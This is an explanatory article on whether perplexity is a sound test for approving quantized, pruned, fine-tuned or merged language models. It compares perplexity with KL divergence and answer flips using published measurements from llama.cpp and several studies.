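# Perplexity as a test for approving modified language models, and what it misses

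## What perplexity measures and how it is used to approve modified models

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a piece of text. The model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The higher the probabilities it gives to the tokens that actually come next, the lower its perplexity. Speech-recognition researchers introduced the measure in the 1970s, and it is still one of the most common scores for language models.

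Perplexity is now also used to approve modified models. Many people shrink a model to fit on a laptop, remove parts to make it faster, train it further on their own data, or combine it with another model. Any of these changes can damage the model, so someone has to decide whether the result is still good enough to use. A common way is to measure perplexity before and after the modification, and to accept the modified model if the number has barely changed. Researchers disagree about how much to trust this test.

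### From token probabilities to a score

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, in units called nats. A token with probability 1 adds nothing, a token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 nats, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Perplexity is the exponential of the average, as Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it:

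PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens scored, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to token i, given all the tokens before it.

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8 to the four tokens of a text, the NLLs are 0.693, 1.386, 2.303 and 0.223. Their average is 1.151, and the exponential of that average, the perplexity, is 3.16. On average, the model did as well as if it had guessed among 3.16 equally likely tokens. The token with probability 0.1 accounts for half of the total NLL.

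The evaluator picks the text in advance, and the model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens, even where it would have written something else. In the example, the model gave the third token only a 10% chance, so it would probably have written a different one, but the fourth token is still scored with the correct third token as context. When a model answers a question, however, each token it produces becomes context for the next, so a wrong digit in a sum remains in the context for every token that follows.

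Perplexity is easy to compute because it is scored on fixed text. The model can process a whole passage in one pass, and nobody has to write questions or grade answers. However, the score does not directly measure how well the model performs when it continues from its own output.

### Four ways to modify a model

**Quantization** stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, mainly to save memory. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes the formats of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary computers. One of its simplest 4-bit formats splits the weights into blocks of 32, keeps one scale for each block, and rounds every weight to one of 16 integers. Multiplying the integer by the scale approximates the original weight. The version of Llama 3.1 8B that Kurt tested takes about 15 GiB at 16 bits and 4.6 GiB in a newer 4-bit format. Engineers also quantize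 the KV cache, the stored keys and values of earlier tokens that a model reads to produce the next one. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (Calver, 2026) reports that this cache takes roughly 17 GB for the same model with a context of 128,000 tokens, slightly more than the weights take at 16 bits.

**Pruning** removes weights, channels, layers or expert subnetworks to make a model faster and reduce its memory use. Deleting scattered single weights often saves little time on ordinary graphics processors, because the matrices keep their shape. Deleting whole channels saves more time. *POP* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model ran 1.14 times as fast after 20% pruning and 1.38 times as fast after 40%. Pruning and quantization are together called compression.

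**Fine-tuning** deliberately changes a model's behaviour by continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It can teach the model to follow instructions, use the vocabulary of a trade or decline harmful requests.

**Merging** combines the weights of two or more fine-tuned models into one model without further training, in the simplest case by averaging them. People merge models hoping to get the skills of several while using only as much memory as one, without needing the data they were trained on.

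### The gate in practice

A gate is a rule that approves or rejects a modified model. Calver describes the usual routine as running some benchmarks, checking that perplexity has not degraded beyond a threshold, and deploying. *MIAO* (2026), a method for choosing low-precision arithmetic for hardware, defines the threshold as T = (1 + ε) × the perplexity of the 16-bit model, where ε is the tolerated rise. If the 16-bit model has a perplexity of 8.00 and the tolerance is 1%, a modified model with a perplexity above 8.08 fails.

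The text used to measure perplexity is usually WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, or C4, a large scrape of web pages. Contributors to llama.cpp use the WikiText-2 test set by convention, according to the program's documentation page, *Perplexity*. Papers that propose a new quantization method tend to include a table with a row for each method and a column for each corpus. *CALM* (2025) is typical and compares its method with four others on both corpora. Large developers also use perplexity to report quality. In its release announcement, *Gemma 3 QAT Models*, Google reports that simulating low precision during training cut the perplexity loss from 4-bit quantization by 54%. Perplexity is commonly used because it needs no task labels and is therefore a quick check, according to *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed models for finance.

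Kurt's measurements illustrate the data available to an approval test. The table shows eight of the 13 quantized versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The rise in perplexity is calculated from Kurt's figures, and the benchmark mean covers five tests, of arithmetic, common sense, instruction-following, general knowledge and truthfulness.

| Format | Size reduction | WikiText-2 perplexity | Rise | Benchmark mean |
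|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 (original) | – | 7.32 | – | 69.47 |
| Q8_0 | 46.9% | 7.33 | 0.1% | 69.41 |
| Q6_K | 59.0% | 7.35 | 0.4% | 69.23 |
| Q5_K_M | 64.4% | 7.40 | 1.1% | 69.36 |
| Q5_0 | 65.2% | 7.43 | 1.5% | 69.92 |
| Q4_K_M | 69.4% | 7.56 | 3.3% | 69.15 |
| Q4_0 | 71.0% | 7.74 | 5.7% | 67.98 |
| Q3_K_M | 75.0% | 7.96 | 8.7% | 68.07 |
| Q3_K_S | 77.2% | 8.96 | 22.4% | 65.49 |

A tolerance of 1% would approve only the 8-bit and 6-bit versions here, while 5% would approve everything down to Q4_K_M. Calver mentions a rise of less than 0.1 points as an example of a good average result. Used as a rule, that threshold would accept Q5_K_M and reject Q5_0, which has the highest benchmark mean in the table, though Kurt warns that a half-point gain over the original may well be noise. *Broken on Arrival* (2026), an examination of quantized models in public registries, records rises of 4.2% and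 5.1% for two published 4-bit builds, both of which a 1% tolerance would reject. The tolerance therefore strongly affects which versions are approved, and people set it largely by custom.

### The same model can have many perplexities

Test corpora are longer than most models' context length, so the evaluator has to cut the text into windows. The model predicts tokens near the start of a window badly because they have little context before them, and how the evaluator handles those tokens changes the score a great deal. Hugging Face scored the large version of GPT-2, which accepts 1,024 tokens, on WikiText-2 in two ways. The same model had a perplexity of 19.44 with separate windows and 16.44 when the windows overlapped by half and each token counted only once.

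Tools also differ in how they calculate perplexity. *Maverick* (2026), a system for running models privately on someone else's hardware, had to use two conventions to match its baselines. One is llama.cpp's, which splits the text into chunks of 512 tokens and scores only the second half of each. The other scores 512 tokens after 1,536 tokens of context.

*Rethinking Perplexity* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic figures. It measured the perplexity of Llama 3.2 and Qwen models on C4 and found that widening the window from 16 to 1,024 tokens cut perplexity by 57% to 62%. It also compared scoring in windows of 1,024 tokens, which it calls sliding, with scoring the whole input at once. For Qwen2.5-14B, the windowed score stayed at 10.12 regardless of input length, while the unwindowed score fell from 10.17 on inputs of 1,024 tokens to 8.16 on inputs of 8,192.

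Sliding windows improve the score in Hugging Face's example and worsen it in this one because the baselines differ. Hugging Face compared overlapping windows with separate windows of the same size, while Cheng and colleagues compared short windows with no windows. In both cases, the score improves when the average token has more text before it.

Quantized models also have lower perplexity on longer inputs. With AWQ, a 4-bit quantization method, Llama 3.2 1B scored 15.2 on inputs of 1,024 tokens and 12.6 on inputs of 8,192. The original model scored 13.81 and 11.24 at the same lengths. Someone deciding whether to approve the quantized model could take the original's short-input score from a paper, measure the quantized model on long inputs, and wrongly conclude that quantization had improved it.

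The remedy is to run both models with the same code, text, tokenizer and window. The measurement then adds very little noise. *FluxMoE* (2026), a serving system that compresses parts of a model and restores them exactly, matched the reference system's perplexity to four decimal places on three large models. But the result still depends on the window length. In the AWQ figures, perplexity rises by about 10% on the short inputs and 12% on the long ones, so under a tolerance of 11% the same model would pass on the short inputs but fail on the long ones.

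### Approving damaged models and rejecting sound ones

A perplexity test can approve a model that has lost something its users need, or reject one that would have served them well. Tightening the tolerance makes the first error rarer and the second more common. That tradeoff would be acceptable if perplexity at least ranked modified models in the right order.

Chen and colleagues state the assumption behind the gate when they write that lower perplexity indicates that a pruned model "maintains a probability distribution close to that of the dense model" (the original). This does not follow from the definition of perplexity, which uses only the probability the model gave, at each position, to the token that actually came next. If that token keeps its probability of 0.3, the other 0.7 can be redistributed across the rest of the vocabulary without changing the score. Detecting that change requires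 comparing the whole distributions, for example with KL divergence. In practice, low perplexity and closeness to the original distribution often go together, but the paper's own results for Qwen3-32B, with 20% of the model pruned, show how far they can diverge. Týr, a competing method, searches in advance for the best places to prune, while POP chooses them as the model runs.

| Qwen3-32B | WikiText perplexity | Question-answering mean | Generation mean | HumanEval (coding) |
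|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.02 | 68.28 | 55.09 | 37.81 |
| Pruned with Týr | 7.20 | 68.16 | 35.68 | 0.00 |
| Pruned with POP | 8.44 | 64.24 | 53.04 | 39.63 |

An approval test that allows perplexity to rise by up to 5% would accept the Týr model, whose perplexity rose 2.6%, and reject the POP model, whose perplexity rose 20%. Both decisions would be wrong for anyone who wants a model to write code or work through arithmetic.

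I would not rely heavily on the zero, partly because the POP team ran the competing method itself. The Týr model also still solves 44% of MBPP, another set of programming problems, against 78% for the original. It therefore probably hasn't lost all its coding ability, and something narrower, such as a failure to produce answers in the expected form, may explain part of the collapse. The POP model is damaged too. It loses four points on question answering, where the Týr model loses almost nothing, so somebody who needed only short answers would be right to prefer the model with the lower perplexity. Elsewhere in the same results, perplexity clearly and correctly signals damage. Wanda-sp, an older method, raised Qwen3-8B's perplexity from 9.00 to 785, and the model's generation mean dropped from 60.61 to 8.97.

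Fine-tuned models typically have higher perplexity even when people rate their output as better, as llama.cpp warns its users. A perplexity test meant to detect damage can therefore also wrongly reject a model for the changes that fine-tuning was intended to make.

### Dilution

Averaging is another reason to expect wrongful approvals. Suppose one kind of token, say the digits of account numbers, makes up 0.1% of a test text, and compression cuts the probability the model assigns to each of those tokens from 0.5 to 0.05. The NLL of each rises by ln 10, or 2.30 nats, but the average over the whole text rises by only a thousandth of that, 0.0023 nats. A perplexity of 8.00 would then become 8.00 × exp(0.0023), or 8.02.

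Suppose a modification makes the correct token ten times less probable in 0.1% of the test text, so that the model gets those tokens right one time in twenty instead of half the time. Perplexity rises by only 0.23%. To fail a test that allows a 1% increase, the model's average negative log-likelihood (NLL) would have to rise by about 0.01 nats. With the same tenfold loss, the affected tokens would have to make up 0.43% of the text. If they stayed at 0.1%, their probability would have to fall about 21,000-fold. Perplexity would not change at all if every other token became 0.23% more probable, for instance by going from 0.5 to 0.50115.

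Real models show the same gap between the average and the extremes. In the measurements that llama.cpp publishes for Llama 3 8B, the 4-bit Q4_K_M format raises WikiText-2 perplexity by 2.8%, and the median token loses 0.02 percentage points of probability. The worst-hit 0.1% of tokens lose at least 56 points. Random noise from rounding explains only part of these losses, because noise alone would cause equally large gains, and the 0.1% of tokens with the largest gains have a minimum gain of only 27 points.

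## The case for perplexity as a gate

Engineers who approve models by perplexity can accept that an average hides large losses on a few tokens, because they claim only that perplexity is a sound first check. They argue that it takes little compute, has little sampling noise, immediately reveals a broken model and correctly ranks compressed versions of the same model. *SparseGPT* (2023), which introduced a way to prune very large models in one step, calls it a "challenging and stable metric" for judging compression. *Is Finer Better?* (2026), a study of low-precision number formats, uses perplexity first to spot problems, then turns to benchmarks. Some developers treat it as more than a first check. *Maverick* reports that its quantization left the perplexity of two Qwen models within 0.04% of the reference, and concludes that the quantization loses practically no accuracy.

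### Cost and sampling noise

Measuring perplexity requires no questions or grading, and it takes little text. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) scored compressed models on 20 samples of WikiText-2 and again on all 1,940. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.985 and ranked the models in the same order. Individual scores differed by 2.21 points on average and by up to 5.80, so 20 samples are enough to rank versions, but using them to apply a 1% tolerance is risky. Scoring the original model on the same 20 samples cancels part of that error.

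Perplexity has low noise because it averages many observations, each graded on a continuous scale. Suppose compression turns 5% of the answers on a 1,000-question test from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right. The standard error of the change in accuracy is √(0.10/1,000), or one percentage point, so the test cannot distinguish a one-point loss from no loss. Suppose also that compression changes the NLL of individual tokens by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. Over 250,000 tokens, the standard error of the average change is 0.3/√250,000 = 0.0006 nats, or 0.06% of perplexity. The real error is larger because neighbouring tokens are not independent, but it is still small compared with a 1% tolerance.

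*Signal and Noise* (2025) tested the advantage of a continuous scale. It replaced the usual score on each benchmark with the NLL of the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. With this change, comparisons between models of 150 million parameters better predicted comparisons between models of one billion parameters on 90% of the benchmarks. This supports likelihood scores in general more than it supports perplexity on WikiText-2, because the paper scored the answers to the benchmarks' own questions.

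### Broken models

Perplexity is most reliable at detecting models that compression has ruined. In *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models*, pruning 30% of Nemotron-Mini-4B gave a perplexity of 52.69 when the pruning removed scattered single weights and 4,775 when it removed whole attention heads. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, report similar collapses from careless 4-bit quantization. Perplexity rose from 7.46 to 142 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 8.82 to 35,162 for Qwen3-1.7B, and both models failed simple copying and recall tests. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), which is otherwise critical of perplexity, also found that it clearly flags unusable quantized models. Any plausible tolerance would reject such models.

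### Why a lower loss should mean a more capable model

Developers train language models by minimizing average NLL, which they call the loss. To predict the next token of a proof or a program well, a model needs some of the knowledge that went into writing it. A model with a lower loss should therefore do better on tasks that use that knowledge.

*The case for 4-bit precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2022) provided early large-scale evidence that perplexity tracks accuracy in quantized models. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer ran more than 35,000 experiments on models from 19 million to 176 billion parameters, with weights stored in 3 to 16 bits, and found that four bits per weight almost always gave the best accuracy for a fixed amount of memory. Across these experiments, perplexity on web text had a correlation of −0.94 with mean accuracy on four tests of common sense and word prediction. They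 concluded that perplexity was "sufficient and preferable" for evaluation, but reported accuracies in the main text because perplexity is hard to interpret.

They also noticed that one way of spacing the 4-bit values was the best by perplexity, while a different one sometimes scored higher on accuracy. They attributed this to noise in the accuracy scores. That is plausible, but a real difference that perplexity misses would have produced the same disagreement.

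*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the argument to unrelated models. "Compression" here means storing text in fewer bits, not shrinking the model. If a model gives the next token a probability p, an encoder can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. Huang and colleagues measured bits per character because models split text into tokens differently. A model with a perplexity of 8 needs 3 bits per token, or 0.75 bits per character if its tokens average four characters.

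They compared this score with results on 12 benchmarks for 31 models from many developers. The correlation was about −0.95 within each of three areas: knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. It was much weaker when the text did not suit the task, such as web pages for mathematical ability or code for general knowledge. This counts against testing every model on Wikipedia. They left out fine-tuned models, which no longer predict arbitrary text in the same way, and limited the context to 1,900 tokens.

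Later work suggests the relationship is less simple. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the coding comparison with newer models in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* and found no clear correlation. After they gave every model a short round of extra training on answer formats and tested more languages and tasks, they found a correlation of −0.956, but with the logarithm of the benchmark score instead of the score itself. The fit was visibly worse for single tasks than for the average. Missing or badly formatted answers had apparently distorted the benchmark scores and hidden part of the relationship.

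Other studies have found that loss can fail to predict task performance. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) produced pairs of models with the same architecture and loss, but one model in each pair did better on tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined data from earlier training experiments and found that, in most cases, task performance did not improve predictably with scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) is more favourable. It found that loss predicted task performance regardless of the size of the model or its training data. On some tasks, however, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold. If compression can push a model back above such a threshold, a small rise in perplexity could mean the loss of an entire ability, though the study examined training,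 not compression.

The evidence that matters most for a gate comes from comparing versions of one model, because a gate compares a model with a slightly damaged copy of itself. Even a very strong correlation across different models is weak evidence of how well a gate works. Models that range from 19 million to 176 billion parameters differ so much in both perplexity and accuracy that those differences dominate the correlation. In the study by Huang and colleagues, benchmark averages typically missed the fitted line by 3.1 points. That is more than the change in seven of the eight quantized versions of Llama 3.1 8B in the table above, which Kurt measured to be within 1.5 points of the original.

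### Ranking versions of one model

Sathyanarayanan and Xu made that comparison for 4-bit activation quantization. Activations are the intermediate values that a model computes for each token, as opposed to its stored weights. Four bits allow whole numbers from −7 to 7, and the quantizer rounds each value to the nearest multiple of a step size s:

s = α × (largest absolute value in the token's activations) / 7

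With a clipping ratio α of 1, a largest value of 7 gives a step of 1, and no value moves by more than 0.5. If the same token also has a value of 70, the step becomes 10 and every value below 5 rounds to zero. To handle such outliers, engineers can lower α, which cuts the largest values down and makes the step smaller for the rest. They can also multiply the activations by a rotation matrix, which spreads an outlier over many values, and undo the rotation after rounding.

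Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested 18 settings on four models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. Some settings used the clipping ratio that gave the lowest perplexity, and others were deliberately worse, with too much clipping, random rounding or no rotation. They compared every pair of settings for the same model to check whether the one with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more accuracy. They measured accuracy on closed-book questions, which the model answers from memory, and on questions about long documents (LongBench) and short passages (CoQA). For comparison, they ranked the same settings with two probes made of random tokens, one for retrieving a value paired with a key and one for copying a repeated sequence.

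| Share of pairs in the right order | Closed-book questions | LongBench | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 perplexity | 33 of 34 (97%) | 21 of 23 (91%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |
| Retrieval probe | 27 of 34 (79%) | 74% | 72% |
| Copying probe | 88% | 91% | 83% |

The 34 pairs reuse the same 18 settings, so they are not 34 independent tests. Allowing for this, the 95% interval for the closed-book result runs from 85% to 100%. Perplexity did at least as well as either probe on all three kinds of task, so a more specific test is not necessarily a better one.

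The results for Qwen3-1.7B are an example of correct ordering. The original model has a perplexity of 9.39 and correctly answers 35.5% of TriviaQA questions and 14.4% of NQ-Open questions, the two closed-book tests. The rises and mean losses below are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Setting | Perplexity | Rise | TriviaQA loss (points) | NQ-Open loss (points) | Mean loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
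| Rotated, α = 0.7 (lowest perplexity) | 10.86 | 16% | 5.9 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| The same, with 4-bit weights | 11.25 | 20% | 9.4 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| Rotated, α = 1 | 11.99 | 28% | 10.7 | 5.6 | 8.2 |
| Rotated, α = 0.5 | 14.19 | 51% | 11.7 | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| Not rotated, 6 bits | 14.98 | 60% | 23.0 | 9.0 | 16.0 |
| Rotated, random rounding | 16.80 | 79% | 22.5 | 10.3 | 16.4 |

The mean loss grows with every rise in perplexity, so choosing the one of these settings with the lowest perplexity would have lost the fewest answers. The same was true of the clipping ratio on Llama-3.2-3B, where the value with the lowest perplexity lowered the TriviaQA score by 5.9 points, while leaving α at 1 lowered it by 11.6.

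### The size of the loss

The same table shows that perplexity is a poor measure of the amount of damage. Going from α = 0.5 to the unrotated model raises perplexity by only 6% but adds about 6.5 points to the mean loss. Going from the unrotated model to random rounding raises perplexity by another 12% but adds only 0.4 points.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu attribute the jump to the kind of error. After rotation, rounding errors behave much like random noise. Without rotation, outliers make the step so large that many smaller values become zero, which deletes part of the signal. They trust the order only while the error resembles noise. They found that unrotated models could be worse at retrieving information from their context than rotated models with similar perplexity.

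Even with the best settings, the models lost more accuracy than their perplexity suggested. With full rotation and the clipping ratio chosen by perplexity, perplexity rose by 6–16% while closed-book accuracy fell by 10–23% in relative terms, mostly through the loss of rarely known facts. On Llama-3.2-3B, for example, perplexity rose by 7% and TriviaQA accuracy fell by a tenth, from 56.2% to 50.3%.

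The two percentages are in different units, so one being larger proves little by itself. In a more convincing control experiment on the same model, replacing the rounding error with random noise of equal power barely changed perplexity, from 8.84 to 8.94, but increased the loss on TriviaQA from 11.6 points to 36.1. No formula that converts perplexity into lost answers could fit both cases.

A gate that allowed perplexity to rise by 1%, or even 5%, would have rejected every setting in these question-answering tests. The understatement therefore matters most to people who accept a larger rise in return for a faster model.

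### Why the link varies between benchmarks

Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, measured how closely accuracy on six benchmarks follows perplexity. The experiments applied low-rank compression, which replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two smaller ones, to Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Task | Correlation |
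|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest continuation | 0.77 |
| PIQA | Choose the better way to do a physical task | 0.75 |
| ARC-Easy | Answer easier science questions | 0.68 |
| ARC-Challenge | Answer harder science questions | 0.62 |
| WinoGrande | Work out what an ambiguous word refers to | 0.45 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no about a passage | 0.20 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. Perplexity accounts for 59% of the variation in HellaSwag accuracy and 4% of the variation in BoolQ accuracy.

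Xu's explanation is that accuracy on these tests depends on how the model ranks the options, while perplexity depends on absolute probabilities. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.01. If compression halves both, the NLL of the correct answer rises by 0.69 nats, but the model still chooses it. If compression instead leaves the correct answer at 0.02 and raises the wrong one to 0.03, the NLL of the correct answer does not change, but the model now gets the question wrong. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, identified the same mechanism in models of increasing size. They argue that predicting accuracy also requires predicting how much probability the model gives to the particular wrong answers among the options.

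Xu adds that the scoring method matters. On HellaSwag and PIQA, the evaluator adds up the NLL of a whole continuation, which is close to what perplexity measures. On BoolQ, the result depends on a single token, so a slight shift towards "yes" can change many answers. For WinoGrande, Xu notes that its makers removed questions that a model could answer from surface patterns. This explanation is doubtful, because the makers of HellaSwag also filtered their wrong answers to fool models, and HellaSwag has the highest correlation.

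These correlations also don't contradict the 33 correct pairs out of 34. Xu pooled models of many sizes from two families, so the correlation can be low even if perplexity orders the versions of each model correctly. The study also gives no confidence intervals, and it had only 16 to 26 results per type of layer for each compression method.

### What the ranking evidence supports

Among versions of one model made with one family of methods, the version with higher perplexity has usually lost more capability. This is enough for choosing between versions, but a gate also needs a threshold for rejection. Tolerating a 1% increase in perplexity assumes that the corresponding loss of capability is acceptably small, and the ranking results don't measure the size of that loss.

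A perplexity tolerance that works for one model may not work for another. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, aggressive quantization raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B by 44.7%, yet in tests the model largely kept its ability to define rare words. Another model with a nearly identical perplexity curve lost that ability.

Perplexity also does not reliably rank models modified by different methods. The pruned coding models described earlier are one counterexample, and *Damage Predicts Recovery* found another in models compressed for finance. WikiText perplexity ranked the compression methods correctly for classification tasks but not for questions that require calculation. GPTQ, a quantization method, had better perplexity than AWQ but did worse on all the numerical tests.

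Quantized models that differ very little are hard to rank, even when they were made with the same method. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) compared llama.cpp formats on several models and found that perplexity did not consistently worsen as the number of bits fell. Benchmark accuracy gave no clear order either, because from 8 bits down to 4 it stayed close to the original model's and often matched or exceeded it.

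Finally, a single perplexity score doesn't show which ability a model has lost. In the finance study, models pruned with a method called Wanda kept much of their ability to classify text but lost most of their ability to answer numerical questions. An evaluator who saw only their perplexity would know that pruning had damaged the models, but not that they had become unreliable at numerical questions.

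## The case for measuring distance from the original model

People usually compress a model because they want a copy that takes fewer resources to run. An approval test could therefore compare the copy with the original directly, instead of scoring each and comparing the scores. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) argue for this in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They distinguish capability metrics, such as perplexity and accuracy, which rate one model by itself, from distance metrics, which measure how far a modified model's outputs have moved from the original's. They propose reporting two distance metrics alongside the usual scores: KL divergence, which compares probabilities, and flips, which compare answers.

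### KL divergence

If P(x) is the probability that the original model gives token x at some position in a text, and Q(x) is the modified model's, the KL divergence at that position is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is in nats and is zero only if the two models give identical probabilities. Unlike perplexity, the value at each position does not depend on which token actually came next. Evaluators average it over all positions.

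Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, and the one that actually came next is the reference token.

| | Original: reference / other | Modified: reference / other | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.192 |
| Position 2 | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.184 |

Both models have a perplexity of 1/√(0.6 × 0.3) = 2.36, so a perplexity test detects no change. But the mean KL divergence is 0.19 nats, and the most likely token differs between the models at both positions.

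Such exact cancellation is unlikely over a long text. If reference tokens appear about as often as the original model predicts, the average rise in NLL is Σ P(x) × [ln P(x) − ln Q(x)], which is the KL divergence. Over many positions like these two, perplexity would rise by about 21%. Perplexity can stay nearly unchanged despite a large average movement only if the original model predicts the text poorly or the modified model has moved towards that particular text.

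Dutta and colleagues make the stronger claim that symmetric noise leaves perplexity unchanged. They added random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama 2 13B and reported a perplexity of 5.70 at every noise level, while the KL divergence rose from 0 to 0.20 and then 1.86 nats. But the noisy probabilities must be rescaled to add up to one, and rescaling raises the average NLL by an amount equal to the KL divergence. A divergence of 0.20 nats should have raised perplexity to about 7.0. The constant 5.70 suggests that they calculated perplexity without rescaling.

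llama.cpp publishes figures for Llama 3 8B that allow a direct comparison of the two measures. Its perplexity tool runs the original model over WikiText-2 and saves the outputs, which take up 37 GiB for this model. It then runs the modified model over the same text and compares the two models' outputs at every position. The third column below is the logarithm of the perplexity ratio, calculated from the published figures so that both measures are in nats.

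| Format | Rise in perplexity | Rise in NLL (nats) | Mean KL divergence (nats) | Same first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16, compared with BF16 | 0.04% | 0.0004 | 0.00003 | 99.7% |
| Q8_0 | 0.04% | 0.0004 | 0.0014 | 97.7% |
| Q6_K | 0.35% | 0.0035 | 0.0055 | 96.0% |
| Q4_K_M | 2.8% | 0.0278 | 0.0313 | 91.9% |
| Q2_K | 56% | 0.448 | 0.445 | 71.1% |

At four bits and below, perplexity and mean KL divergence nearly agree, so switching from perplexity to KL divergence would change few decisions about these formats. KL divergence is more useful for small changes. Converting the model between two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, raises perplexity by as much as 8-bit quantization does, but its KL divergence is about 50 times smaller. Part of the 8-bit divergence comes from the measuring tool, which rounds the saved outputs and adds about 0.0006 nats by doing so.

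The last column gives a better idea of how much the model's behaviour has changed. The 4-bit build's most likely token differs from the original's at one position in 12.

The tool also prints percentiles of the change in the correct token's probability, which showed that losses were larger than gains at 4 bits. At 8 bits, losses and gains are nearly equal. The probability falls by at least 6.6 percentage points for the 0.1% of tokens with the largest losses and rises by at least 6.4 points for the 0.1% with the largest gains. At 2 bits, these thresholds are 98.9 and 50.0 points.

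These percentiles are needed because mean KL divergence dilutes rare damage, just as perplexity does. In the earlier example, the damage to account-number digits affects 0.1% of tokens. If the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the KL divergence at each digit is 0.83 nats, which adds only 0.0008 nats to the mean. That is less than the 8-bit build's mean divergence.

### Flips

A flip is a test question whose answer changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after the model is modified. Dutta and colleagues counted flips in five chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with 6 to 70 billion parameters. They tried six quantization schemes, three at 8 bits and three at 4 bits, on seven tasks covering general knowledge, science, common sense and word prediction.

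Accuracy mostly stayed within two percentage points of the original model's, but as many as 13.6% of answers flipped. The model with 13.6% flips also lost 2.4 points of accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Cohere's Command R+ is a clearer example of hidden change, because it scored 69.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both before and after 8-bit quantization, yet its answers flipped on 12.4% of the problems. Only one scheme, which used GPTQ to store weights in 8 bits and left activations at 16, consistently produced very few flips.

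Flips do not include changes from one wrong answer to another. Counting those would have raised the MMLU figures by about 43%. Pruning produced a similar pattern. As Dutta and colleagues removed more weights or more of the final layers from Llama 2 13B, flips rose steadily, even while MMLU accuracy barely changed.

The two distance metrics, KL divergence and flips, ranked the combinations of model and quantization scheme in nearly the same order on MMLU, with a Spearman correlation of 0.981. Dutta and colleagues calculated KL divergence on the answer options of the same questions they used to count flips, so this does not show that KL divergence on Wikipedia would predict flips on an exam.

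### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

Quantization corrects almost as many answers as it spoils, which seems odd. On a test with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. A model that gets most questions right also has more right answers that could change than wrong ones.

Dutta and colleagues attribute the balance to the margin between the probabilities of the model's top two answers. Quantization shifts the probabilities slightly, which changes the answer only if the margin is small. Margins tend to be smaller when the model is wrong. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the average margin was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. One 4-bit scheme therefore changed 13.2% of the wrong answers but only 5.0% of the right ones.

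The original model answered 63.2% of the questions correctly. The modified model got 5.0% of those wrong, which lowered accuracy by about 3.2 points. It also changed 13.2% of the original's wrong answers, or 4.9% of all answers, and about half of these became right, adding back 2.4 points. Accuracy therefore fell by only 0.8 points, although 5.65% of all answers flipped between right and wrong. If the changed wrong answers had been spread randomly over the other three options, only a third would have become right. The proportion is higher because the correct option is often the model's second choice.

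This also explains why easier tests have fewer flips. Across the five models, the same 4-bit scheme flipped 5.7% to 10.9% of answers on MMLU, but only 3.8% to 6.7% on PIQA, which is easier and tests physical common sense.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) found the same cancellation across 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, using published results for individual questions. The median comparison had flips on 12.0% of questions, and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. Accuracy was exactly the same in 145 comparisons, but some answers had flipped in 128 of those. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

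Most of these comparisons involve quantized models that volunteers submitted to a public leaderboard in the Llama 2 era. Newer models from a commercial supplier had far fewer flips, with a median of 4.8%, but their accuracy also changed less, by 0.9 points. In both groups, the flip rate was about five times the change in accuracy.

Cancellation can also make it hard to choose between two compressed models. Singh quantized Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits with GPTQ and with AWQ, using the same sample of text to calibrate both. The two resulting models' average GSM8K scores differed by only 0.58 points, although one was right and the other wrong on 17.7% of the problems. In five of eight combinations of model and test, changing the calibration sample reversed which method scored higher.

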